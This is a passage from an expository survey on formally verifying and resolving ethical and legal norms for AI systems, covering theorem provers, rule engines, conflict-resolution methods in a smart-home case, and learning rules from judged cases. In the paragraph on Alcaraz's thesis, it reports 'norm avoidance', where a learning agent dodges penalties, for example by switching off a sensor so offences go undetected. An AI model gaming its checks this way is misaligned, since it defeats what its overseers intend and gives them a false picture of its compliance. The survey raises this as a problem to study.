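- The Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. The code covers only the objective.
- The Act prohibits some systems that exploit people's social or economic situation. The code lists only age and disability.
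- The Act's ban on harmful social scoring has no restriction to public authorities. The code applies only to systems that public authorities use.

The pattern suggests that the code follows the European Commission's draft of 2021, which had narrower prohibitions.

Benzmüller and colleagues admit that LogiKEy does not eliminate open texture, but they argue that it helps experts deal with it. The experts propose a precise reading of a vague term, use the provers to see what follows, and revise the reading if the results are unacceptable. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld describe the goal as a *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. The work on Gewirth supports this argument, since the search for a valid proof revealed missing premises, which critics can now examine.

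The opposing worry is that a formal theory hides the choices behind it. Once a team settles on a reading, the file contains a predicate such as `harm` or `prohibited` and a few rules about it. Later users see a valid proof, but not the readings the team rejected or never considered. The encoding of Article 5 shows that this can happen even in a few lines of code with the law quoted beside them.

The reply is convincing for the people who revise the file, especially if they include someone with the authority to interpret the law, but it offers little protection to anyone who receives only the finished version. The fox case is a better model for those recipients because it keeps both parties' readings as alternative sets of assumptions on top of the same general rules, so a judge can see exactly where they differ. An official who used the encoded Article 5 to check a private company's harmful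 social-scoring system, however, would find that the social-scoring rule did not apply. Nitpick could even supply a countermodel to the claim that the rule prohibits the system, and nothing in the countermodel would indicate that the Act itself has no exclusion for private companies.

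## Checking a theory with provers, model finders and rule engines

A countermodel to the misencoded Article 5 would be correct about the formulas in the file, but not necessarily about the article itself. Every check on a formal theory has this limit. A proof shows that a claim follows from the encoded statements, a countermodel shows that it does not, and a model shows that the statements are consistent.

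### Six questions about a theory

Benzmüller and colleagues list six tasks for an ethical or legal reasoner and divide them between provers and model finders:

| Task | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance checking | Does the planned action comply with the norms? | Proof |
| Non-compliance analysis | If not, why not? | Countermodel |
| Entailment checking | Does a given obligation follow from the norms? | Proof |
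| Non-entailment analysis | If not, why not? | Countermodel |
| Consistency checking | Can all the norms be true together? | Model |
| Inconsistency analysis | Which minimal set of norms is in conflict? | Proof of a contradiction |

A conflicting set is *minimal* if removing any one member ends the conflict. To show this, the designer needs a proof of the contradiction and a model of each set that remains when one statement is removed. The proof alone is not enough because it may use an unnecessary statement. In the data protection example, the proof uses seven statements, including axiom D, and removing any one of them leaves a consistent set.

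A consistency check does not show whether an agent complies with its norms. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives the example of Jade, who has a duty to drive on the left but drives on the right. This description is consistent even though Jade has broken the rule. The paper's compliance check searches for a proof that the agent has a duty contrary to what it plans to do. If the search finds a proof, the plan violates the norms; otherwise, the failed search yields a countermodel.

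A proof therefore counts against the action in this check, but in its favour in the table. The difference matters when the norms do not cover an action or a tool runs out of time, because a system that requires a proof of compliance would then block the action, while one that looks only for violations would allow it.

### A checking session in Isabelle

Suppose a designer wants a smart home to delete recordings of people who have not agreed to them. The theory so far has one norm and two facts about a clip from the doorbell camera, with O for "it is obligatory that":

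```
N1:  for every r, personal(r) ∧ ¬consent(r) → O delete(r)
F1:  showsFace(clip)
F2:  ¬consent(clip)
```

The designer first checks that the theory is consistent by running the model finder Nitpick, which soon finds a model. The designer then enters the expected conclusion, `O delete(clip)`, and calls Sledgehammer, which selects statements that look relevant and sends them to several outside provers. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer suggests a short proof command. Isabelle checks this command itself, so a bug in an outside prover cannot add a false theorem to the file.

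Here Sledgehammer finds nothing, so the designer runs Nitpick on the same conclusion. It returns a countermodel in which the clip shows a face and there is no consent, but the clip is not personal and nobody has to delete it. The theory never links faces to personal data. The designer adds the missing axiom:

```
N2:  for every r, showsFace(r) → personal(r)
```

Sledgehammer now finds a proof from N1, N2, F1 and F2. The designer should repeat the consistency check, because the new axiom could bring the clip under a norm that conflicts with N1, such as a duty to keep recordings of burglars.

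The countermodel showed the gap but not how to fill it. Recording that this clip is personal would also have produced the proof, but the gap would have reappeared with the next clip.

Nitpick prints its models as text, in a notation that few newcomers know. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* describes a visualiser that turns this text into a graph, with labelled points for worlds and arrows for the relations between them. Isabelle's `try` command searches for a proof and a countermodel at the same time, which is useful when a designer does not know whether a claim is true.

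### What Leo-III adds

Leo-III is an automatic prover for higher-order logic that a designer can use instead of Isabelle. It has built-in support for many modal logics and for Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation, so the user can write formulas in those logics directly. *The Higher-Order Prover Leo-III (Extended Version)* (2018) adds that the prover produces detailed proof certificates, which are useful when someone else has to check the result.

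*Extensional Higher-Order Paramodulation in Leo-III* (2019) compares Leo-III with other provers on standard benchmark problems. Assisted by three first-order provers, Leo-III solved 25 more higher-order problems than the prover Satallax 3.0 and 31 more than Isabelle/HOL, margins of 1 to 2 per cent. It solved 18 problems that no other system solved, while a newer version of Satallax solved 17 such problems and the prover Zipperposition solved 15. Since each prover solves some problems that the others don't, it makes sense for Sledgehammer to call several.

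These benchmarks contain general higher-order problems and modal logic problems, but they do not test reasoning about obligations. Benzmüller and colleagues knew of no other implementation of conditional deontic logic with quantifiers, so they had nothing to compare theirs with.

Routine consistency checks are worthwhile because they can find errors that experts miss. LEO-II, the predecessor of Leo-III, found a contradiction in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Scholars had studied the argument for decades without noticing the contradiction. The logician Dana Scott had already published a variant with a slightly different definition, and Nitpick confirmed that his version is consistent.

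### Time-outs and undecidability

No algorithm can determine, for every formula of higher-order logic, whether it is valid. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if there is none. A time-out therefore doesn't show whether the formula has no proof or the prover just needed more time.

Benzmüller and colleagues' files show how easy it is to overlook that a timeout doesn't rule out a proof. They gave Sledgehammer 20 seconds to derive a contradiction from the data protection norms in system E. It timed out, and a comment in the file reads "Can Falsum be derived? No." That answer is correct, but it is justified only by the model of the same norms that Nitpick had found one line earlier. A failed Nitpick search is also inconclusive, because Nitpick only checks models up to a certain size.

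Critics object to HOL because it is undecidable. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that easy problems can stay easy after translation. This answer covers decidable logics such as system E without quantifiers. However, legal norms usually need quantifiers because they apply to every data item or every driver, and first-order logic is already undecidable. Much of the objection is therefore about quantifiers, which a designer could avoid only by listing every case or restricting the language in some other way.

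Their other reply is that the provers work well in practice. In the data protection example, they proved the contradiction in standard deontic logic in a few milliseconds. A more expressive language can even make proofs easier to find. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* cites a short argument by the logician George Boolos about a function that grows extremely fast. In the kind of first-order calculus that automatic provers use, the shortest proof of the argument's conclusion has too many steps to write down in this universe. With one higher-order definition, provers find a proof in milliseconds.

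That example is less reassuring than it looks, because a person had to supply the definition and Boolos designed the argument to demonstrate such a shortcut. Costantini (2020) observes in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that theorem proving is hard enough to need human help in many cases. The formal proof of Gewirth's principle is one such case, since its designers wrote out the main steps and left only the details to the provers.

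#### A logic with only infinite models

The clearest failure Benzmüller and colleagues record occurred in a student project on T-STIT, where Isabelle's finite model finders did not respond because the logic has only infinite models.

Ordinary assumptions can rule out finite models. If every moment has a later one and time never runs in a circle, there must be infinitely many moments. The designer then cannot do three of the six tasks, because there is no finite model to confirm consistency or show why a claim fails. The model finder also cannot distinguish a consistent theory of this kind from a contradictory one, since its search fails in both cases.

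One could instead describe an infinite model by hand and have Isabelle check it, but this takes much more work. Another option is to limit time to a fixed number of steps, but this changes the theory. Number theory can cause similar trouble. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto point out that adding infinitely many mathematical objects to Gödel's theory rules out the small finite models in the literature.

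### Rule engines

Most answer set programming (ASP) engines first *ground* the program, replacing each variable with every value it can take, and then search for answer sets. This is fast when the facts form a finite list, but it can produce far more output than needed.

*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a man who either goes to the opera or stays at home each day, and always stays at home on Mondays. The solver clingo returns 64 answer sets, one for each way of filling the other six days. If the user asks only about Tuesday, it still returns 32.

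Their own engine, s(CASP), skips grounding and works backwards from the question. For the question of when he goes to the opera, it returns a single answer, any day except Monday, and a *justification tree* that lists the rules and facts behind it. On this program, xclingo, an explanation tool for clingo, took ten times as long because it had to process every answer set.

The tree also covers negative conclusions, for which s(CASP) automatically generates a second set of rules that specify when each statement fails. In one example, the program recommends a lens implant for a short-sighted patient and gives reasons for rejecting the alternatives:

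- He cannot afford laser surgery, because he is a student and his parents are not rich.
- Glasses would be impractical, because he plays sports.
- Contact lenses are unsuitable, because he is afraid to touch his eyes.

The first reason rests partly on missing information. The program assumes that his parents are not rich because it contains no fact that they are, though it contains none that they are poor either. A doctor who reads the tree can see this assumption and ask the patient about it, whereas a bare list of conclusions might hide it. Showing such assumptions addresses a weakness of the ASP ethics programs, which permit an action if nobody has recorded its harm.

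*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) applies the same engine to legal rules. s(LAW) is intended to help legal experts who do not program, and can express both the program and its justifications in everyday language.

*A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026) treats missing information more directly. It concerns checking compliance with technical standards before final testing, when documents may be incomplete or contradict each other. Each factual claim can have evidence for it, evidence against it, both, or neither, so a reviewer can distinguish a component that failed a test from one that nobody has tested.

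Reasoners for *defeasible logic* let the designer rank rules so that one can override another. Lawyers and law students who used PROLEG, a legal reasoner based on the programming language Prolog, found explicit exceptions easier to handle than ASP's `not`, and PROLEG's developers changed the language accordingly. SPINdle, a well-known defeasible reasoner, accepts only rules without variables, so another program must ground the rules first.

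Tools can differ enormously in speed. On one set of norms about evaluating licensed material and publishing the results, the ASP solver DLV2 processed 50 situations in under 0.06 seconds, while Arg2P, which builds a graph of the arguments for and against each conclusion, took more than 30 minutes. With 200 copies of the norms and only 10 situations, PROLEG and SPINdle each needed more than 15 seconds, and clingo was the fastest. These results are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on real law, because copying a few norms lengthens a rulebook without making it more varied.

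| Tools | What they can express | Measured speed | Explanation | Learning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle/HOL | Many embedded logics, with quantifiers | Milliseconds for small examples; some searches time out | Proofs and countermodels | High |
| Leo-III | Built-in modal logics and one conditional deontic logic | Strong on general problems; no deontic benchmark | Proof certificates | No published evidence found for deontic users |
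| clingo, DLV2 | Rules with exceptions over finite lists | Fastest on the licence norms | Answer sets without reasons, unless the user adds a tool | Exceptions through `not` can be hard to follow |
| s(CASP) | Also unlimited ranges of values | Ten times faster than xclingo on the opera example | Justification trees in plain language | Readable output; the rules still need a programmer |
| PROLEG, Arg2P, SPINdle | Exceptions or rankings of rules | Slower on the licence norms | Traces from PROLEG, argument graphs from Arg2P | Explicit exceptions suit lawyers |

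The speeds in different rows come from different problems, so comparing them does not show whether HOL provers or rule engines are faster. A designer could sensibly use Isabelle while the meaning of the norms is still in dispute, then switch to a rule engine once the norms are stable. The designer would then have to translate the theory, and Isabelle's proofs would not rule out mistakes in the translation.

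### Who can use these tools

The most detailed account of teaching LogiKEy comes from a course at the University of Bamberg that ran for three successive winters from 2022/23. The course required no programming experience. Each year a handful of computer science and philosophy students started with a logic puzzle and finished with Gödel's argument. The computer scientists tended to learn the tool faster, and the philosophers were quicker to see why an example mattered.

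Students struggled most with Isabelle's syntax, installing it on different laptops, and understanding the proofs that Sledgehammer found. Small examples they could edit helped most. The students' questions also helped their teachers by exposing, more than once, a wrong definition or a missing premise in unfinished research.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto present these observations as impressions, not as findings from a controlled study. The classes were small and the students chose to take the course, so its success is limited evidence that a hospital's ethics board could use Isabelle. The difficulty with automatic proofs matters particularly to such a board, which would need to understand why a conclusion follows before it could judge the premises.

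### A consistent theory can still be wrong

A consistency check is easy to pass. For example, Nitpick's first model of the smart home theory could be one in which the clip is not personal and the only norm never applies. To make the check more informative, the designer can ask Nitpick for a model in which someone records a visitor without consent and all the norms still hold.

Exploring a theory's consequences can reveal errors that a consistency check misses. In the Bamberg course, students first encode "Carla knows that P" so that its truth depends only on whether P is true. The encoding is consistent and works for the opening puzzle, but Isabelle then proves that if Carla knows one truth, she knows them all. In an ethical theory, the same encoding would imply that a care robot that knows its own name also knows about every patient's allergies. Under a rule that holds agents responsible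 for the harm they knowingly cause, the robot would then be responsible for every allergic reaction to the food it serves.

Scott's version of Gödel's argument is also consistent, but it entails that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have been otherwise. Provers confirmed this consequence, but the proof does not show whether to accept it or change an axiom. Philosophers have proposed further revisions to avoid it.

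Checks before deployment also cover only the rules a machine has at that point. Costantini warns that agents may later learn new rules or adopt new objectives, which designers cannot fully check in advance.

Even a theory that never changes can pass every test and still require the wrong action. If the smart home's designer had written "publish" instead of "delete" in N1, Nitpick would still find a model, and Sledgehammer would prove that the home ought to publish the clip.

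## Resolving conflicts between principles and between stakeholders

A consistency check can show that two norms conflict, but not which should take priority. The doctor's case left this question open too, because the program produced a separate verdict for each principle and did not combine them. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn such verdicts into one decision.

An example in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) can be used to compare ways of resolving conflicts. A family's smart home, which has internal cameras and monitors air quality, detects signs of marijuana in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal where the family lives. The home can alert the parents, alert the police, or do nothing. Reporting the teenager would breach his privacy, and he may not have committed an offence if he uses the drug as medicine. Benzmüller and colleagues cite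 this home as a possible application of an ethical reasoner.

### Ranking the norms

The simplest method is to rank the norms and let the higher one win. Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish *moral rules*, which limit what an agent may do in given circumstances, from an *ethical rule*, which ranks the moral rules and can rank them differently in different circumstances. For the smart home, the moral rules could limit whom it alerts:

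```
privacy:         always                    alert ∈ {nobody, parents}
responsibility:  if a child takes drugs    alert ∈ {parents, police}
law:             if there is an offence    alert ∈ {police}
```

Mermet and Simon's method turns two ranked rules into three requirements:

- If the higher rule applies, the agent must satisfy it.
- If only the lower rule applies, the agent must satisfy that one.
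- If both apply and some action satisfies both, the agent must choose such an action.

Suppose the law ranks above privacy when someone is in danger, and below it otherwise. No action satisfies both rules, so the home alerts the police only when someone is in danger. Alerting the parents satisfies both privacy and responsibility, so if those two rules conflict, the home alerts the parents whichever ranks higher.

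A theorem prover can then try to prove that the home's program always meets these requirements. The explanation is a proof about the program, which is more useful to an inspector than to a teenager who wants to know why the home notified his parents.

The ranking doesn't have to cover every situation. If none of its conditions holds, the method generates no requirements and the home may do anything. If two conditions hold at once and rank the rules in opposite ways, the requirements can contradict each other, in which case no program can meet them.

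A strict ranking also leaves no room for compromise. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, describe a car with two moral rules. Caution requires it to stay below 30 km/h on ice, and respect for other drivers requires it to stay above 80 km/h on a motorway. Caution normally comes first, but they suggest that the order could be reversed on the way to an emergency department. The car would then have to stay above 80 km/h on an icy motorway, even if 50 km/h were the sensible speed. Bonnet and colleagues do not address how to construct the ranking.

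Even a complete ranking may not settle a conflict if obeying one norm triggers another. Suppose the home has these three norms, from most to least important:

1. The law: if the home stores a recording of an offence, it must report the offence.
2. The family: the home must not report a resident.
3. The manufacturer: the home must store a recording of any unusual event.

The norms are defeasible, and there are at least three ways to apply their ranking:

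| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeatedly apply the strongest norm whose condition already holds | Store the recording, do not report |
| Let a norm give way if a stronger norm that requires the opposite has been triggered (the philosopher John Horty's approach) | Store the recording and report |
| Go down the list and keep each norm that the home can obey together with those already kept (Jörg Hansen's approach) | Neither store nor report |

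The first method breaks the most important norm, because nothing has triggered that norm when the program starts. Under Horty's approach, storing the recording triggers the duty to report, which overrides the family's norm. Under Hansen's approach, the home keeps the first two norms and drops the third.

Hansen's result looks best here, since it sacrifices only the manufacturer's norm. Hansen's approach is also the most stable, because adding a norm at the bottom of the list never changes which higher norms the agent obeys. Under Horty's approach, the least important norm determines whether the home reports the teenager, because without that norm the home would have no recording and no duty to report.

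### Ordering the ethical principles

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016), an agent ranks whole ethical principles by preference instead of ranking single norms. The model takes values, moral rules and principles as separate inputs. For example, the value theory specifies that alerting the police betrays privacy, and a moral rule classifies betraying privacy as immoral. Each ethical principle is a test that an action passes or fails.

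The program tests every available action against every principle. It chooses the action that does best on the most important principle and breaks ties using the next most important ones. The list of passes and failures serves as the explanation for the choice. An agent can also apply the process to another agent's behaviour, using whatever information it has about that agent's beliefs and values.

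Suppose the home's designer chooses three principles, in this order:

| Principle | Do nothing | Alert parents | Alert police |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never report a resident to outsiders | pass | pass | fail |
| 2. Do the most good overall | fail | fail | pass |
| 3. Interfere as little as possible | pass | fail | fail |

The first principle excludes the police. The second does not separate the other two options, so the third decides and the home does nothing.

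Now suppose that the home has no connection to the police, and that alerting the parents does the most good of the two remaining options. Alerting the parents then passes the second principle, so the home does it. If contacting the police had been an option, the home would have stayed silent, even though it was never going to choose that option. The decision changes because the second principle compares the options with each other. The designer could prevent this by applying each principle only to the options that passed the one before.

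If every option fails the first principle, the program moves on to the second. If every option fails every principle, they tie, and the program treats them as if they had all passed. Someone would have to read the list of failures to learn that the home had no acceptable option.

### Arguments among the stakeholders

In both of these approaches, one designer can write all the norms. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre instead let the family, the manufacturer and the legal system supply their own, each labelled with the values that it serves. The program builds arguments from the norms and from what the home observes:

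| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the home should alert the parents, and then it should not alert the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, so the home should alert the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should be good to its customers, so the home should not report them unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
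| D | Teenager | Medical use does not count as illegal behaviour | None |
| E | Observation | This use is recreational | None |

A and C conflict with B. D attacks a step in B, and E attacks D. The program looks for sets of arguments whose members do not attack each other and together counter every attack from outside. Such a set is called a *preferred extension* if it is not contained in a larger one. Here there are two: {B, E}, which leads to calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which does not.

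To choose between them, the program uses a ranking of the values: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. It also needs a rule for comparing sets of values, and Liao and colleagues consider two:

- *Democratic*: one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high.
- *Elitist*: one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains a value that ranks no higher than anything in the first.

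Under the democratic rule, the home calls the police because legality ranks highest. Under the elitist rule, the two sets tie because both include health, the lowest-ranked value.

The elitist rule therefore has the unwelcome effect that each side weakens its case by adding another good reason. If the parents had not mentioned health, their side would have won outright, and if the law's case had not included it, the home would have called the police.

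The facts can matter more than how the values are ranked. Without observation E, argument D stands and defeats B, so the home does not call the police under any ranking of the values. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish medical from recreational use from camera footage.

The explanation for calling the police lists the observation and the norms that support B, and then why the program rejected A and C. Part of it is circular, because the program accepts B on the grounds that it rejected A and C, and rejected them on the grounds that it accepts B. The value ranking and the democratic rule resolve this circularity, so a resident should hear about those first.

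The accepted set also contains no instruction to alert the parents, although nobody objected to alerting them. That instruction was only a step in argument A, which the program accepts or rejects as a whole.

Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply values and priorities when they approve a system for sale, although users could set the order of priorities in a system that isn't safety-critical. In this home, the users would presumably be the parents, so the teenager would have an argument in the system but couldn't influence how much weight it gets.

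### Combining norms and ranking the stakeholders

A successor system resolves conflicts in stages. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, do not fix a single ranking of values or stakeholders. Their program goes through up to four levels and can stop as soon as no conflicting obligations remain:

1. It evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately.
2. It puts all the arguments together, so that they can defeat one another.
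3. It puts all the norms together, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
4. It uses special rules to decide which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation.

One example is a smart speaker in Norway whose recordings reveal a grave danger to society. At level 2, the program cannot choose between protecting the users' privacy and reporting the threat while collecting data without permission. At level 3, the manufacturer's norms imply that it does business in Norway, and the law requires such businesses to comply with European data protection law. Together, these norms and the law produce a new argument against collecting data without permission, so there are now three rival sets of obligations instead of two.

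The rules at level 4 put the law above the manufacturer for any device that collects data. They also put the law above the household if there is a grave danger, and the household above the law otherwise. The speaker must therefore comply with the law, including data protection law, and report the threat. It must not protect the users' privacy.

It seems odd to comply with data protection law without protecting privacy. This happens because the designers had listed "comply with the law" and "protect privacy" as incompatible. The duty to report in this example comes from the household's own norms, not from the law. The household's privacy norm had blocked that duty, and the general duty to comply with the law removed the block.

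In the teenager's case, these rules would give priority to privacy, because his smoking poses no grave danger to society. But the home has to record whether such a danger exists. If it has only inconclusive evidence and records neither answer, no rule determines whether the household or the law takes priority, and the conflict remains.

For that situation, Liao and colleagues suggest either letting the agent choose freely or passing on obligations from a largest possible group of extensions that do not conflict. An extended abstract by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, also titled *The Jiminy Advisor*, adds a third option, preset defaults. Free choice is the weakest option because it returns the decision to the agent that the advisor was supposed to guide.

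Replacing one norm can change the result. In a variant of the example, the designers replace the data protection duty with a permission for businesses in Norway not to protect privacy. Level 3 then settles the whole conflict: the speaker must comply with the law and report the threat, and the household's privacy norm and the manufacturer's norm about collecting data without permission are both overridden. The decisive argument combines the law's permission with the manufacturer's statement about its business, so neither stakeholder could have made it alone. For sensitive applications, Liao and colleagues suggest accepting the first level that resolves the conflict, which can avoid such combinations.

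Stakeholders may also have unequal chances to influence the outcome. According to the 2018 proposal, a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this system by adding an agent that learns by trial and error, supervised by advisers that reason by argumentation. Alcaraz includes learning because reasoning from explicit norms often works poorly in large environments where the consequences of an action are uncertain. Experiments in simulated taxi environments measure the agent's rewards and how often it violates norms.

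The thesis also identifies *norm avoidance*, in which a learning agent avoids penalties without doing what its norms are meant to achieve. For example, a smart home that loses points for every offence it fails to report might learn to switch off its smoke sensor so that it does not detect them. Counting violations helps test whether an agent follows its advisers, but does not show whether the advisers ranked the stakeholders fairly.

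### Ranking the options by several criteria

One can also compare the options directly. In *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023) consider a company choosing between three job recommendation systems. They arrange the company's criteria in a tree. Privacy, for instance, divides into how much data a system uses, how sensitive the data are, and the scale of the processing. They rank the systems on each criterion at the bottom of the tree without scoring them, which avoids the arbitrary weights of the doctor's case.

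At each branch, the program treats the rankings below it as votes. Under *Copeland's rule*, an option gets one point for each rival it beats on more criteria than it loses on, and half a point for each tie. The designer can also give some criteria priority over others. The explanation consists of the criteria, their priorities and the ranking at each branch.

Suppose three criteria rank the smart home's options as follows:

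| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teenager's welfare | Alert parents | Alert police | Do nothing |
| Law enforcement | Alert police | Do nothing | Alert parents, who might destroy evidence |
| Privacy | Do nothing | Alert parents | Alert police |

Alerting the parents beats alerting the police by two criteria to one. Alerting the police beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats alerting the parents, by the same margin. Each option gets one point, so all three tie.

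The designer now adds a fourth option, only keeping a log, which every criterion ranks equal to doing nothing. Alerting the police then beats two options and gets 2 points. Doing nothing and keeping a log get 1.5 each, and alerting the parents still gets 1. The home calls the police because the designer listed two versions of doing nothing, even though alerting the parents still beats alerting the police in a direct comparison.

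Priorities between criteria can also determine which system ranks first. In Taheri and colleagues' results, the first system ranks first alone when all criteria count equally. The second system ties with it when fairness and performance take priority over privacy, and the third ties with it when fairness and privacy take priority over performance. The company sets these priorities, so it could choose priorities that favour the system it already prefers.

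The priority rule also doesn't work as Taheri and colleagues describe it. They intend lower-priority criteria to break ties, but under their formula these criteria never do. In one case, the second and third systems tie on fairness, the top-priority criterion. The third system ranks higher on privacy, the next criterion, but the two remain tied in the final ranking.

Like act utilitarianism, this method always leaves a best option, even when every option is bad. A designer who wants the home to be able to reject them all would have to add a separate test, such as a ban, and decide what the home should do if no option passes.

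### Deciding or asking a person

Each method can leave a conflict unresolved, so the designer has to decide whether a default or a person will settle it. Some would have the machine report every serious conflict instead of resolving it.

A tie is a good reason to ask a person, because it means the stakeholders' norms do not settle the question. Tie-breaking rules can depend on details with no moral importance, such as whether the parents mentioned health or how many versions of "do nothing" are on the list. A person can notice this, find out more, and consider something that nobody wrote a norm about. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their advisor can handle only the kinds of situation the stakeholders predicted. A person can also be held accountable for the decision.

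However, the home cannot ask others to resolve the conflict without partly deciding it. If it asks the parents what to do, it has told them, and if it asks the police, it has reported the teenager. While it waits for an answer, it does nothing, which is also one of the disputed options.

Liao and colleagues raise the practical objection that stakeholders cannot be available in real time to advise every device, and that a self-driving car may have no time to wait. People can also inspect a written ranking before anyone installs the system, while a person on call might treat two similar families differently.

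Asking someone is most justified when the delay does little harm and that person already knows the facts. In the smart home example, the home could ask the teenager, who knows whether he uses the drug as medicine. His answer bears directly on argument D, and asking him reveals nothing to anyone else. He might lie. If he says no, the conflict between his family and the law remains, and the home can't ask anyone else about it unless someone has decided in advance who may be told.

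## Where the formal rules come from

Every method of resolving conflicts in the smart home starts with norms already in the program. Experts can write these norms by hand, a program can learn them from cases people have judged, or a language model can translate them from existing text.

### Rules written by experts

Experts wrote nearly all the rules described so far, so there is usually someone who can explain and defend each one. But writing them is laborious, and *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers have long tried to automate the translation of law into logic. Experts also make mistakes, as the encoding of Article 5 of the AI Act shows.

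Dyoub and colleagues think hand-written rules have another limit, which more labour would not remove. They wanted a customer service chatbot to follow its company's code of conduct, which requires qualities such as honesty and empathy. The code does not specify whether the chatbot may call a product "a healthy way to lose weight". The program needs intermediate rules that connect honesty with particular sales claims, and Dyoub and colleagues argue that experts cannot write enough of them to cover every situation. However, experts can often judge a single answer without being able to state a general rule, and learning programs use these judgments.

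### Learning rules from judged cases

*Inductive logic programming* is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The program receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It then searches for a set of rules H such that

B ∪ H entails every example in E⁺ and none in E⁻.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that inductive logic programming suits ethics better than statistical learning does, because agreed moral verdicts are scarce and it can generalise from a few examples. People can also read and correct the rules it learns.

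Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that derives ethical principles in a dialogue with ethicists. In one of their examples, a car has to decide whether to take over from its human driver. The ethicist scores each option on several duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative ones for violating it. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane:

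| Option | Preventing collisions | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one, which gives the positive example (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the other way round gives the negative example (0, 0, −2).

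A learned principle sets minimum values for these differences. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every option counts as preferable to every other, and raises them until the negative example no longer passes. Here it only has to raise the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1. With Δ for the first option's score minus the second's, the result is:

```
Rule after case 1: prefer the first option if
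   Δautonomy ≥ -1
```

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist thinks that the car should take control, which scores 2 higher on staying in lane and 2 lower on autonomy. The rule from the first case gives the opposite verdict, because autonomy was the only duty on which the options in that case differed. GenEth therefore revises it:

```
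Rule after case 2: prefer the first option if
   Δlane ≥ 1, or
   Δlane ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ -1
```

#### What a thin set of cases leaves out

Two further cases bring in duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent harm to people. In one, the driver is speeding to a hospital. In the other, the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. The rule is now:

```
Rule after case 4: prefer the first option if
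   Δlane ≥ 1, or
   Δcollision ≥ 1, or
   Δlane ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ -1 and Δharm prevention ≥ -3
```

Suppose a person is standing in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. Taking control scores 2 higher on preventing harm and 2 lower on autonomy, and the options are equal on everything else. Leaving the driver in control satisfies the last of the rule's three lines, and taking control satisfies none. So the car would let the driver hit the person, even though the rule agrees with the ethicist on all four training cases.

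Anderson and Anderson include this situation as their sixth case, and the final rule handles it correctly. But the final rule has a gap of its own. Under it, an option counts as preferable if it does better on staying in lane, and also if it does better on preventing harm. If a child runs into the road, the driver might swerve into an empty lane while the automatic control would stay in lane and hit the child. Each option would then count as preferable to the other, so the system would treat them as equally good. None of the six cases set staying in lane against harm to a person, so GenEth could not learn from them which matters more. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect further ones to refine the rule.

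GenEth reports a contradiction when two training cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and the ethicist then has to add a duty or use a finer scale. This check does not catch consistent bias. If ethicists always put the driver's autonomy above the speed limit, their verdicts would never contradict each other, and GenEth would learn a rule that lets every speeding driver carry on.

To evaluate the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four fields, including assisted driving and reminding patients to take medication. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. The 88% somewhat overstates how well the program did, because about 60% of the questions were training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed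 in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

#### Training a chatbot

Dyoub and colleagues used a learning program that works through cases one at a time and revises its rule when necessary. A trainer describes each answer that a sales chatbot might give and labels it as unethical or not:

| Case | The chatbot's answer | Trainer's label | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
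| 2 | Makes a claim with supporting evidence | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence |
| 3 | Tells customers that they will become fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | Unchanged |
| 4 | Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence or spreads a false belief |

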